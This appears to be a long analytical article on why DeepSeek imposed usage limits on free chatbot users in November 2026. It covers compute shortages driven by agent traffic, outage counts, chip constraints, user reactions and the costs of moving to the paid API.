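The input cap also limits cache misses. Newly pasted text is almost never in the cache, so the model has to process it from scratch. Under the cap, a message can add at most about 24,000 new tokens of Chinese, which cost 0.36 cents at the off-peak rate. A message that filled the million-token window would cost 15 cents at the same rate.

Users can split a long text into parts, so the cap saves computing only when they give up or shorten the text instead. If someone pastes 200,000 characters in five parts, the model processes the same 120,000 tokens as it would in one go, and writes five replies instead of one. The cap may still help DeepSeek spread the load, since five medium-sized jobs over ten minutes are easier to fit in at a busy hour than one huge job.

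The cap also makes the inactivity cut-off more effective. If users could easily paste a blocked conversation into a new one, the model would have to process it all anyway, and the cut-off would annoy people and save very little. With the cap, most people will bring a summary or start afresh, both of which take little computation.

Neither restriction affects someone who chats all day in short, recent conversations. DeepSeek limits that person with the daily quota, the only one of the three limits that directly reduces the number of replies. In the earlier example, two people each send 60 messages in two hours. If each message has 50 tokens and each reply 450, the person in a new conversation costs DeepSeek about 1.9 cents at off-peak API prices, more than four fifths of it for writing the replies. The person whose story already runs to 200,000 tokens costs about 5.5 cents if the cache is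 still there.

The second person uses 14 times as many raw tokens as the first but costs only about three times as much to serve at these prices, because nearly all the extra tokens are cache hits. A quota on raw tokens would therefore cut off the storyteller far too early relative to the cost, while a quota on messages would be too generous. The fairest method would weight each kind of token roughly by its API price.

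The three limits also reduce the load on different machines. DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding separately so that it can expand each as needed. The cut-off and the input cap mostly reduce the load on the prefill machines. The quota reduces the load on both, and it also frees GPU memory, because each reply needs a cache there while the model writes it. If DeepSeek was short of capacity for writing replies, as it may well have been with so many people chatting at once, the cut-off and the input cap would not have been enough.

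## Why DeepSeek ran short of computing capacity

DeepSeek told free users that it lacked computing power, but did not explain why. The press blamed a shortage of chips and rapid growth in the use of V4.1 Flash, especially by agents. Good evidence supports both explanations, though the most quoted demand figures do not measure the load on DeepSeek's servers.

### Growth on OpenRouter

Most reports took their demand figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models and publishes weekly token counts. According to Yicai, V4.1 Flash processed 15.8 trillion tokens there in the week of 14 September, just after its release, and 59.2 trillion from 9 to 15 November, 3.7 times as many. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave 33.6 trillion for 19 to 25 October, so use rose by 113 percent in the first five weeks and by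 another 76 percent in the next three.

These figures understate the growth, because the two later ones cover only one version of the model. DeepSeek released an update, V4.1 Flash 1017, on 17 October, and OpenRouter counted it separately from the original. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a weekly column on OpenRouter's rankings, has figures for both versions. Some of the numbers below are calculated from the weekly changes it reported.

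| Trillion tokens on OpenRouter | Original V4.1 Flash | Version 1017 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–20 September | 15.8 | – | 15.8 |
| 5–11 October | about 41 | – | about 41 |
| 12–18 October | 32.8 | 3.7 | 36.5 |
| 19–25 October | 18.0 | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| 26 October–1 November | 14.9 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| 2–8 November | 17.6 | 56.0 | 73.6 |
| 9–15 November | 15.5 | 59.2 | 74.7 |

Combined use of the two versions on OpenRouter grew to 4.7 times its September level, an average increase of 21 percent a week. But it grew by only 1.5 percent in the last week before the limits, so growth on OpenRouter doesn't explain why DeepSeek acted on 15 November in particular. Either the shortage had been building for weeks, or the extra pressure came from somewhere else.

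DoNews said version 1017 succeeded because its price was low, it used tools well, and developers could switch to it without changing their code. DeepSeek had also increased demand by cutting its API prices when it launched V4.1 Flash in September.

### The 801 percent jump

Some reports, including *Пользователям DeepSeek начали урезать лимиты* (2026) on the Russian site Lifehacker, said that V4.1 Flash's weekly use had risen by 801 percent to 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 to 25 October.

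The reported increase is an artefact of the release date. Version 1017 came out on a Saturday and OpenRouter's week ended on the Sunday, so its first "week" lasted two days at most. It processed 3.72 trillion tokens in that time. A rise from 3.72 to 33.6 trillion is about 803 percent, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Meanwhile, the original version lost nearly half its traffic, apparently mostly to the new one.

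Combined use of both versions rose by 41 percent that week. This figure overstates the growth, because the week before included a five-hour outage. Compared with the week of 5 to 11 October, use rose by about 26 percent over two weeks, which is fast but far short of a ninefold increase.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's count is a poor measure of the load on DeepSeek's servers, for two opposite reasons.

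The weekly totals include requests that other companies handle with their own copies of V4.1 Flash, and they don't separate those requests from the ones DeepSeek handles. DeepSeek probably handles a substantial share, since 21st Century Business Herald reported that access through OpenRouter failed during DeepSeek's October outage.

The second, much more important reason is that OpenRouter does not count requests that developers send straight to a company's own API, or anything people type into a chatbot app or website, as Yicai Global pointed out. It therefore misses the entire free tier and most of DeepSeek's paying customers.

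OpenRouter's figures leave out heavy use of DeepSeek's official API, including by users of Harness, DeepSeek's agent program. In early November, DeepSeek disclosed that Harness users were consuming about 92 trillion tokens a day on that API, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026). That is about 644 trillion a week, nearly nine times what both versions of V4.1 Flash processed on OpenRouter. Harness also sends some requests through OpenRouter, but DoNews put these at only 2.35 trillion tokens a week.

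OpenRouter had also missed most of the traffic in summer. The older V4 Flash topped its ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August. 界面新闻 noted in *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* (2026) that OpenCode, another platform for developers, processed 8 trillion tokens with the same model on one day of that week. Free trials accounted for 5 trillion of those tokens.

### Why agents use so many tokens

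An agent sends the model a request at every step of a task, and each request includes the context so far. Suppose an agent looking for a bug has read 50,000 tokens of code and then takes 40 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes and test results. By the end it has sent the model about 2.8 million tokens, though the user may see only a short message that the bug is fixed.

21st Century Business Herald attributed the November limits mainly to agents. It cited Anthropic's finding that a typical agent task uses about four times as many tokens as ordinary chat, and a task shared among several agents about 15 times as many. It also cited OpenRouter data showing that agents accounted for 80 percent of tokens.

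The Herald's main example was WorkBuddy, an office agent from the Chinese internet company Tencent. WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users in September, more than seven times as many as a quarter earlier, and they used it 836 million times that month. It handled 9 billion task requests between its launch in March and the end of October, and its token consumption had grown fiftyfold since its early days. Tang Daosheng, a Tencent executive, said WorkBuddy consumed far more tokens than the company's chatbot, Yuanbao.

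These figures cover all of WorkBuddy, which offers several models, and the Herald did not report what share of requests went to DeepSeek's. The Herald argued that cloud companies normally run their own copies of DeepSeek's models for WorkBuddy, but send excess requests to DeepSeek's official API when those copies are full. Some users also connect WorkBuddy to the official API themselves. According to the Herald, this made WorkBuddy one of the largest outside channels into DeepSeek's API.

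The overflow claim is plausible, but the Herald gave no figures and named no cloud company that had confirmed it. Its evidence was that WorkBuddy and Yuanbao also failed on a large scale during several of DeepSeek's outages, when they should have kept working if they relied entirely on separate copies. But the failures could also have come from users' own connections to DeepSeek. Developers who had lost DeepSeek's API might also have overloaded the cloud companies' copies by switching to them, which would be overflow in the opposite direction.

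The Harness figures are stronger evidence for the same explanation, because they come from DeepSeek and concern its own API. Harness had 271,000 daily users in the week to 30 September, 429,000 a week later and 1.54 million in the week to 4 November. On average, each used about 60 million tokens a day. The earlier example of a two-hour chat, with 60 messages in a new conversation, uses about 0.9 million. Even the person with the 200,000-token story uses about a fifth as much as the average Harness user.

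China's total use of AI models was about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026). In November, one company's agent program was using two thirds of that amount.

### How much more work is that than in early 2025?

Raw token counts overstate the growth in computing work, because most of an agent's context comes from the cache. DeepSeek published a baseline at the start of March 2025, in an overview of the system that served its V3 and R1 models. The baseline covered the app, the website and the API for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February.

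In that time, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Cache hits made up 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56 percent. DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers and a peak of 278. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips, for an average of about 1,800 chips in use.

Harness alone now uses almost 120 times as many tokens as all of DeepSeek's services did in early 2025, but the cache works much better. In a two-hour sample of V4.1 Flash traffic that DeepSeek disclosed in December 2026, 97.2 percent of input tokens were cache hits, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). If that rate also applies to Harness, the model has to process only about 2.6 trillion of Harness's 92 trillion daily tokens from scratch. That is about ten times the 266 billion daily cache misses that DeepSeek's services had in early 2025.

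Each miss also takes less than a quarter of the work it took on V3, measured by the number of weights used per token. On that basis, prefill for Harness takes about twice as much work as prefill for the whole company did in February 2025. At a hit rate of 95 percent, it would take nearly four times as much. This estimate leaves out the work of writing replies, for which DeepSeek has not published a total, and the extra work of searching very long contexts.

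So the increase is much smaller than 120-fold, but still large for a program DeepSeek released only in August. DeepSeek also needs computing capacity for the free chatbot, other developers' software and the training of new models.

The same two sets of figures also show how the traffic has changed. In 2025, the model's context averaged about 5,000 tokens while it wrote. The average request in the December sample had 98,000 tokens of input. Few people type or paste that much into a chatbot, so most of the sample probably came from agents.

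### How many outages?

DeepSeek's servers had visible problems before November, but news outlets disagreed about how many. Yicai counted at least five incidents since October, Lifehacker eight, and Chaping ten. All three cited or appeared to rely on DeepSeek's status page.

DeepSeek appears to have had ten incidents between early October and 15 November 2026. *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026), a page on outages.live, a site that copies companies' status reports, listed nine in the 90 days to 7 November and described the latest six. Another page on the site, *DeepSeek Web/Chat Degraded Performance* (2026), recorded one more just after midnight on 15 November, Beijing time. DoNews counted five incidents in October in its report on that outage, so the three that outages.live did not describe must date from the first days of October.

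| Approximate date, Beijing time | What was affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 October, three incidents | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 October | Chat and API slow | Unknown |
| 15 October | Chat and both main APIs | Nearly 5 hours |
| 20 October | Search | Unknown |
| 27 October | API slow | Unknown |
| 3 November | Chat and both main APIs | 110 minutes |
| 7 November | Chat, search and both main APIs | Unknown |
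| 15 November | Chat slow | Unknown |

Lifehacker's count of eight may exclude the search failure, which did not directly affect chat or the API, and the incident on 15 November, which may have happened too late for its source to include. Yicai's figure of "at least five" is correct but low.

The totals for the year are harder to reconcile. DoNews described the outage on 15 October as the 44th incident of 2026. Five more would bring the total to 49 by 18 November, when the Herald reported 57. Perhaps the Herald counted an outage separately for each service it affected. Even by DoNews's lower count, there had been about 39 incidents before October, or more than four a month. The autumn rate was moderately higher, at ten in a month and a half.

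Most incidents were also short, with a median of 15 minutes on outages.live. Lifehacker reported that the V4.1 Flash API had been available 99.46 percent of the time from August to October. That means about 12 hours of downtime if the figure covers all three months, or about 6.7 hours, most of it on one day, if DeepSeek measured from the model's release on 10 September.

### 15 October and 7 November

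DeepSeek's status page recorded the start of the outage at 8:11 a.m. Beijing time on Thursday 15 October, and DeepSeek reported at 12:49 p.m. that it had applied a fix and was monitoring the results, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026). The Herald reported that the outage ended at 1:04 p.m. DeepSeek later refunded what developers had spent from 8 to 14 October and promised to prevent a repeat.

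Yicai cited industry analysts who suspected that a shortage of computing power had caused the outage. DeepSeek said it had found the cause but did not disclose it. The outage began before DeepSeek's peak pricing hours, which start at 9 a.m., so demand should have been lower than later in the morning. During the outage, some users guessed that DeepSeek was preparing a new model, and two days later it released version 1017. A mistake during that preparation could explain the outage at least as well as too much traffic.

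Chat, search and both main APIs failed again at 3:11 p.m. Beijing time on Saturday 7 November. DeepSeek reported a fix within about a minute, although outages.live still listed the incident as open five minutes later. Chatbot users saw a message saying the server was busy and asking them to try again later, according to Sputnik's *DeepSeek因算力不足限额使用，免费模式可持续性引关注* (2026). A Yicai headline that evening quoted DeepSeek as giving an average success rate of 91 percent. If that refers to requests during the incident, about one in eleven failed. The November incident looks more like overload than the October outage does, but DeepSeek gave no cause.

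DeepSeek's free chatbot was down on both the app and the website for more than ten hours on the night of 29 to 30 March 2026, according to tests by Caixin. The AI-generated timeline on Caixin's page spans almost 13 hours, including a brief recovery after midnight. For users of the free chatbot, the Herald was therefore wrong to call the October outage the longest global one since DeepSeek's founding. The claim can be true only if "global" means that the chatbot and the API failed together, since Caixin described only a chatbot outage.

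The March outage also weakens the Herald's account, in which DeepSeek had minor slowdowns in the first half of the year and long outages from October. The March outage was very long, and it happened months before V4.1 Flash and Harness existed. Outages alone are therefore weak evidence that agents caused the autumn shortage, and the token figures are much better evidence.

### Money without enough chips

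DeepSeek had plenty of money by November. Chaping cited media reports of two funding rounds in 2026. The first raised about 50 billion yuan in June, including 20 billion from Liang Wenfeng. The second raised about 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, from nearly 30 investors in October. The investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai. Observers expected most of the new money to go into computing infrastructure.

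But DeepSeek could not freely spend the money on the best chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections between chips, but the United States restricted that too a year later. DeepSeek's entire service ran on H800s in early 2025, so it could not freely buy more of the chips it already used. The rules for particular chips have since changed several times. Sputnik listed export controls as a cause of the November shortage, and Chaping wrote that access to Nvidia's best chips was getting steadily harder, but neither gave details of the rules then in force.

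The alternative is Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. According to Chaping, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Part of the data centre could open at the end of 2027 or the beginning of 2028 at the earliest, too late to help people who ran into the limits in November 2026.

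On 1 December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said that the chips were already handling substantial production traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not disclose how many of the chips it had or when it had started using them. They may have been running before the limits on free users and still not been enough, or they may have arrived afterwards.

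The same software works with Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. This does not show that DeepSeek has any of these chips, since it publishes the software for companies elsewhere to use as well.

The number of chips the agents need can be estimated from DeepSeek's figure for revenue per card. DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend card in the sample earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). At those prices, the input of an average request in the sample costs about 0.0047 yuan, and a 500-token reply adds 0.002 yuan. To earn 118 yuan an hour, a card must handle about 17,700 such requests an hour, or 42 billion tokens a day. At that rate, Harness's 92 trillion daily tokens would require about 2,200 cards running around the clock. With 2,000-token replies, they would require about 4,100.

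This estimate is a minimum, because DeepSeek needs enough chips for the busiest hours and older chips would each do less work. Still, the Ulanqab plan is for 40 to 70 times as many chips. If the estimate is roughly right, a few thousand more modern chips would have made a big difference in November. DeepSeek either could not get them in time or was using the chips it had for something else, most likely training.

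### Training, paying developers and free users

A company in DeepSeek's position has to divide its chips among training new models, serving the paid API and running the free chatbot. Yicai reported this as an industry view of the November limits, and DeepSeek's 2025 overview shows a trade-off between serving users and training. At the time, DeepSeek used all the servers in the system to answer users during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when fewer people were online. Longer or heavier use therefore left less computing capacity for new models.

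Liang reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his team knew how it should train its models but that a lack of computing power was holding it back. That belief would probably make him reluctant to take chips away from training to serve users. Huawei's chips might ease this conflict. Zhong Xinlong of CCID, a Chinese research institute, told Science and Technology Daily that moving more everyday service to domestic chips could free high-end ones to develop the next models.

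DeepSeek has a clear financial reason to favor its API over its free chatbot. By its own figures, it earns 118 yuan an hour off-peak from an Ascend card serving developers, and about twice that at peak prices. It earns nothing from the same card when the card serves the chatbot. Chaping wrote that in DeepSeek's place it would also restrict free users first, to protect paying customers.

Whether limiting free users can solve a shortage driven by agents depends on the free tier's share of the load, which DeepSeek has not published. API prices give a rough comparison. Assuming the cache rate from the December sample and 500-token replies, an average Harness user's daily use costs about 61 cents at off-peak prices, while ten short chatbot questions in a new conversation cost about 0.3 cents. By this measure, about 330 million people each asking ten such questions a day would equal the load from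 1.54 million Harness users. If the model reasoned for 3,000 tokens before each answer, the number would fall to about 45 million.

The free tier could therefore be a small or large part of the load, depending mainly on how many people use it and how often they turn on reasoning. If it accounted for 30 percent of the load and the limits cut it by a third, that would free 10 percent of DeepSeek's capacity. If all other use grew by 20 percent a week, close to the average on OpenRouter that autumn, that growth would fill the freed capacity in about five days. If the free tier accounted for half of the load, the freed capacity would last about 11 days.

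A small cut in load can still help a lot in the short run, because delays grow sharply as servers approach full capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a request takes is proportional to 1 / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. At 98 percent, that value is 50. If DeepSeek cut the load by a tenth, to about 88 percent, the value would fall to 8.5, so requests would take about a sixth as long. DeepSeek's real system is more complicated, but this is a good reason to restrict free users at busy hours even if agents cause most of the load. DeepSeek could also impose the limits immediately, without waiting for chips or losing revenue. And because the chatbot and the API both offer V4.1 Flash, machines that stop serving one can probably serve the other.

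Developers' demand kept growing after the limits. Version 1017 reached 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 23 to 29 November, 69 percent more than two weeks earlier, according to 金融界's AI-generated market note *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026). DeepSeek's service held up reasonably well at the start of December. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026) reports that the platform service failed for 14 minutes, and its *DeepSeek problems on 3 December 2026* (2026) reports that the chatbot slowed down for six minutes. The limits may have helped, and so may the new Ascend chips, but DeepSeek has not published figures that would separate their effects.

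## How users reacted

Most people who used the free chatbot in November 2026 probably noticed no change. Someone who asks for a recipe, a translation and help with a spreadsheet in one day is unlikely to reach the quota, paste 40,000 characters at a time or reopen last week's chat. Yicai expected the limits to have little effect on such light users. One contributor to *Deepseek限流影响几何？* (2026), a discussion on the Chinese electronics site ZOL, found the free allowance entirely sufficient for chat and used the paid API for work.

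The complaints came mainly from people who had spent weeks or months on one conversation, and from people who used the chatbot very heavily.

### What people lost with an old conversation

People could usually still read a blocked conversation, but a new chat started without its context. How much that mattered depended on what they were using the conversation for.

People revising a thesis or a long report usually have the document in a file. They lose what they had already told the model, for example that chapter three is final or that the supervisor wants "participants" instead of "subjects". They can recover nearly all of this in an hour by copying the instructions from an exported history into a new chat with the current draft. A 30,000-character thesis fits into one message. It is harder for people who used a chat to store material, because they have to find each item in the export and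 paste it in again. Chaping mentioned medical case data, reading for postgraduate entrance exams and business templates that people had kept in the app for a long time.

Novelists had more at stake. Some of those Chaping described returned after a pause of only a few days to find a chat of 400,000 or 500,000 characters blocked. The export saves the novel, but the model no longer has details such as the scar on the heroine's left hand. A 4,000-character summary is only 1% of the length of a 400,000-character book and will probably omit such details. A cast list, a plot outline and the full text of the last two chapters work better and should all fit into one message. With these, an author can continue to the next chapter but has to watch for contradictions that the model might have caught before. Writers who already kept such notes lost little, but those who relied on the chat to keep track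 of everything have to compile them from the export.

The most emotional complaints came from people in long role-play or companion relationships. Many of the comments Zhidx read under DeepSeek's official social media account were about text games, interactive fiction, role-play or companionship. One user compared the interruption to a break-up, and another wrote, in a post that Chaping reproduced, that being cheated on had hurt less.

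Such a companion exists only in the conversation. The same model answers everyone, but it teases one user and consoles another because it continues each conversation in the style of the earlier exchanges. A summary replaces hundreds of examples of that style with a description such as "affectionate, sarcastic, hates mornings". Chaping compared a new chat window to a lover with amnesia.

An export can still restore more of a companion than a summary would, because the user can paste in the most recent 40,000 characters unedited, giving the model a long sample of the character's voice. The text may also matter more than the particular model. DeepSeek brought V4.1 Flash to the app in September, so a companion from the spring had probably already been through a change of model and carried on because the conversation was still there. The closest substitute is to import the whole history into a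 program that uses the paid API, as ifanr and Chaping both recommended. Even then, some people will feel that they are talking to a copy.

Two articles on Sina, a Chinese news portal, described these losses. *养了三个月的AI人设说没就没，7天不活跃限制能不能取消？* (新品实验室, 2026) was about an AI persona "raised" for three months, and *DeepSeek限7天长对话，我攒的AI角色扮演档还能续吗？* (数码基础课, 2026) was about role-play "save files". Both carry a notice that AI generated them from public information, so they are poor evidence of what any actual user lost. The advice to re-enter a character's key settings in a new chat is still sensible.

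Another contributor to the ZOL discussion used the website more than 100 times a day to look up walkthroughs, modifications and patches for video games, until a "server busy" notice appeared. They tried two Chinese competitors, Qwen and Ernie, but found that both made things up. They then moved to the paid API, at an estimated 5 to 10 yuan a day for the same amount of use. They had no long conversation to lose and needed more replies, so an exported history would not have helped.

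### The reviews in Apple's store

The argument soon spread to the app stores. In the four days after the limits began, Chaping counted 1,042 new one-star reviews and 1,136 new five-star reviews in Apple's store for mainland China. On 17 November, 203 one-star and 196 five-star reviews appeared in less than 12 hours, about one and a half times the average pace over the four days.

The roughly even count doesn't establish that users were evenly split, mainly because Chaping gave no figures for the days before. If DeepSeek normally received 900 five-star and 100 one-star reviews in four days, the limits added about 940 one-star reviews and 240 five-star ones, or about four critics for every defender. If it normally received 100 of each, the defenders slightly outnumbered the critics.

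Some five-star reviewers were clearly responding to the critics. Chaping quoted one who celebrated DeepSeek's break with "useless users" and another who welcomed the limits because they would let the company concentrate on training. Others may never have heard of the limits. Organised groups could also have posted a few hundred ratings on either side, though Chaping reported no sign of coordination.

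People who write reviews are also unusual. *DeepSeek限额，C端付费的前奏？* (2026), an opinion column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, put DeepSeek's monthly users at about 127 million in March, which makes 1,042 people fewer than one in 100,000. A small and motivated group could therefore determine the result. This doesn't mean that nearly everyone else was content, since most dissatisfied users never review an app.

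Zhengzai Xinwen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek限额后差评激增* on 17 November that DeepSeek had a rating of 2.6 in Xiaomi's app store, where 6,360 of about 13,000 reviews were negative. Its rating in Apple's store was 3.8. The outlet reported a surge of bad reviews in several stores, but the Xiaomi figures appear to be running totals, which would include complaints about earlier outages. Even so, the Xiaomi figures are a good reason not to treat iPhone owners as typical of all users.

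About one in ten negative reviews asked for a paid membership, according to Chaping. If the same is true of the one-star reviews it counted, that is roughly 100 people. The number of angry users who would have paid is probably higher, since a reviewer can want a membership without mentioning it.

### Critics, would-be customers and defenders

Much of the anger was about interruption. One reviewer, who called DeepSeek a "dead whale" after the animal in its logo, complained of a "server busy" message after barely two exchanges. Other people reported getting two hours of use, so this user may have run into an overloaded server or used up most of the quota earlier in the day. Another reviewer was baffled by the 72-hour deadline and predicted that nobody would use Chinese AI if this continued. Chaping also reported, based on a screenshot, that a threat of self-harm over the limits led to a police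 visit.

Other users wanted a paid plan. Zhidx found many requests for one under DeepSeek's social media posts, often from people who hoped to keep their old conversations. Yicai reported suggestions for monthly, quarterly or annual plans. One commenter objected that charging money would not by itself solve a shortage of computing power. These reports did not specify how much people would pay. The video game enthusiast on ZOL, who tried paying, thought heavy users were naturally unhappy about the sudden move from free use to metered billing.

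Chaping made the bluntest case for DeepSeek. It argued that users had never paid for the app, so they had no reason to treat the company as a villain for giving them less when supply was short. They should accept a free gift gracefully or learn to use the API. This is a strong defense of limiting how much people can use the app, because DeepSeek had promised a free app and a quota doesn't break that promise.

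The argument that DeepSeek can restrict a service it provides for free is weaker for old conversations. DeepSeek let people build up chats of several hundred thousand characters, and they organised their work around being able to continue them, so they would expect some warning before a limit stopped them.

The TMTPost column defended the limits as an engineering decision by a company that puts research first. DeepSeek's long-term aim is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and the column treated the chatbot as a by-product. It quoted Liang Wenfeng telling investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had put little effort into consumer products, and that at one point it had not even wanted to keep its consumer users but could not drive them away. 21st Century Business Herald was less approving but drew a similar conclusion. It suggested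 that leading open-model developers short of computing power might gradually give up on free users.

Liang's remarks make it believable that research came first, but the column's figures on the shortage are less reliable. It claimed, without naming a source, that daily users had grown from 120 million to nearly 200 million by June while computing capacity grew by only about 8.3 percent. The 120 million daily users is also close to the column's figure of about 127 million monthly users in March. Unless nearly everyone used the chatbot every day, at least one of these numbers is wrong or measures something else.

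Some of DeepSeek's defenders went further and argued about which users deserved the servers. A commenter quoted by Zhidx said DeepSeek was not designed for role-play or companionship and should not treat them as its main purpose. Some app store reviewers called chat a waste of resources. A company can reasonably choose what its product is for, but calling chat a "waste" is a judgment about its value. By the earlier estimates, two hours in a 200,000-token story cost less than a tenth as much to serve as an average Harness user's day, though only the Harness user pays.

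Nearly all the users quoted in these reports were Chinese. Lifehacker told its Russian readers that users had begun to complain, but it relied on IT Home, and its own comment section was empty when the article was new. The only other reaction from outside China is the Reddit post about blocked chats. One post is not enough to tell whether users abroad were as angry as the reviewers in China, or as divided about who should get to use the servers.

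### The complaint about secrecy

Yicai criticised how DeepSeek introduced the limits more than the limits themselves. It reported that the lack of transparency had upset some affected users, and argued that a product of this size needs clearer rules. The TMTPost column, though sympathetic to DeepSeek, also faulted the company for setting inconsistent thresholds and for giving neither a unified explanation nor a date for lifting the restrictions.

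A shortage of chips is a good reason to limit free use, and DeepSeek may not have had the computing capacity to lift the quota. But it could have published a page explaining the rules in an afternoon, so the shortage is a poor reason for keeping them vague. Someone can therefore accept every argument for the limits and still think that DeepSeek treated its users badly.

DeepSeek's notices did give a reason and a deadline, but people learned of the deadline only after they had missed it, and of the quota only after they had used it up. A student who knew that 20 messages were left for the day could save them for the hardest chapter instead of using them on small talk.

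There are two reasonable arguments for keeping the quota vague. If DeepSeek adjusts it to server load, any published number would soon be wrong, and users might take it as a promise. An exact number would also help people who connect automated programs to the free website stay just below the limit. DeepSeek could still show each user's remaining allowance, which its website code already seems able to fetch, or at least explain what counts towards it.

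Neither argument works for the inactivity deadline, because the notice already stated it and knowing it in advance would mostly have helped people save their work. With a week's warning, a novelist could have asked the model for a list of characters and an outline while the old chat still accepted messages.

Warning users would have required some extra computing, because people would have reopened long conversations to save what they needed. If a million users had each reopened one conversation of 200,000 Chinese characters that was no longer in the cache, the model would have had to process about 120 billion tokens from scratch. By the earlier estimate, Harness alone requires about 2.6 trillion such tokens a day, so this would have equaled about 5 percent of one day's prefill for Harness, or less than 1 percent a day if spread over a week. Ten million such conversations would have added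 less than 7 percent a day over the same week, and DeepSeek could have asked people to reopen them at night.

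## The paid API and the missing subscription

A blocked user who wanted to continue the same conversation in another DeepSeek program had to pay for the API. According to Chaping, the user could export the history, import it into Harness or a program called chat-demo, and enter an API key. DeepSeek had released chat-demo on Friday 13 November, two days before users began to report the limits.

DeepSeek's developer guide *Multi-round Conversation* explains that the user's program has to send the whole conversation so far to the API with every request, so an imported file works as well as an earlier chat.

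### From the app to chat-demo

ifanr wrote its instructions for people who had never heard of an API. The user opens the developer platform from DeepSeek's website, logs in with a phone number or a WeChat account, and adds credit. The platform also has a page for API keys. A key is a long string of characters that works like a password for spending the credit. The user then opens chat-demo in a browser, enters the key and imports the old chats. On a phone, they can add the page to the home screen so that it opens like an app.

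Chat-demo looks almost the same as DeepSeek's own website, according to Zhidx's *梁圣再放大招* (2026). DeepSeek built it to demonstrate a larger release for developers. Previously, a developer who wanted a chatbot that could search the web, read a PDF and understand speech had to connect several services and pass the results between them. Developers can now turn on web search, file reading and link reading with a setting, and DeepSeek's servers do the searching and reading and add the results to the context, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). DeepSeek also began selling text recognition, speech recognition and speech synthesis as separate services.

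DeepSeek probably had blocked users in mind when it made this release. It includes an import function for old chats, which those users need but which is not much use to a developer looking for sample code. DeepSeek presented the release as a way to save developers work and has not linked it to the limits.

### What is still hard without programming

Yicai warned that the API would be less convenient for ordinary users, who would have to deal with separate billing and set up other software. Chat-demo removes most of the setup, but users have to look after their own key and history.

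Chat-demo stores the key, the conversations and any images in the user's browser, which Xinzhiyuan's *DeepSeek全家桶API正式开放！你也能造一个DeepSeek了* (2026) praised as secure. But a story continued on a laptop does not appear on the phone, and clearing the browser's data can delete it. ifanr's guide includes advice on storage and syncing. The simplest precaution is to keep the exported file and export a new copy now and then.

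Anyone who obtains the API key can spend the account's credit. Because users pay in advance, a thief or a badly configured program can spend only what is in the account, so it makes sense to start with a small amount.

A friend who can program could put a copy of chat-demo online for other people. But DeepSeek requires anyone who offers a service to the public to turn on its safety check and take on duties such as reviewing content, registering the model and labelling AI output, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

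### A month's API bill

The API is very cheap for most chatbot users. The next table shows 30-day bills for two imaginary users at V4.1 Flash prices, which DeepSeek left unchanged when it updated the model in October.

The light user starts one new conversation a day and asks ten questions in it, with 50 tokens per question and 500 per answer. The heavy user sends 50 messages a day in a single story that already has 200,000 Chinese characters, or 120,000 tokens. Each message has 50 tokens and each reply has 450, so the story reaches 870,000 tokens by the end of the month and still fits in the context window. Neither user uses reasoning or web search, and the cache lasts from one day to the next.

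| US dollars per month | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text (cache hits) | 0.002 | 2.23 |
| New or imported text (cache misses) | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Replies | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Total, off-peak | 0.09 | 2.66 |
| Total, peak | 0.19 | 5.32 |

The off-peak total is about 0.63 yuan for the light user and 17.7 yuan for the heavy user. The heavy user pays about 28 times as much but sends a thousand times as much old text.

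Reasoning raises both users' bills. With 3,000 reasoning tokens before every reply, the light user pays 63 cents off-peak and the heavy user $5.36. DeepSeek had reasoning on by default for its earlier V4 models, so new users may want to check the setting.

The heavy user's bill depends mostly on the cache. If DeepSeek deleted the cache every night, the bill would be about $4.80. If the program changed something, such as the time of day, at the start of the text with every message, there would be no cache hits and the bill would be about $112.

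Other companies that host V4.1 Flash charge different rates for cache hits. Merge's page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a price comparison for developers, lists $0.0042 per million tokens at DeepInfra and $0.03 at Baseten, compared with DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.003. The same story would cost about $3.40 a month at DeepInfra and $23 at Baseten. For a long conversation, the cache price matters much more than the output price that companies usually advertise.

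The extra functions can cost more than the model. According to The Paper's *DeepSeek开放全家桶应用API* (2026), DeepSeek charges 5 yuan per 1,000 searches, 5 yuan per 1,000 web pages fetched, and 1.5 yuan per 10,000 characters read aloud. One search per question would add 1.5 yuan to the light user's 0.63 yuan. Reading every reply in the story aloud would add about 169 yuan to the heavy user's 17.7 yuan, which might surprise someone used to hearing a companion's voice for free.

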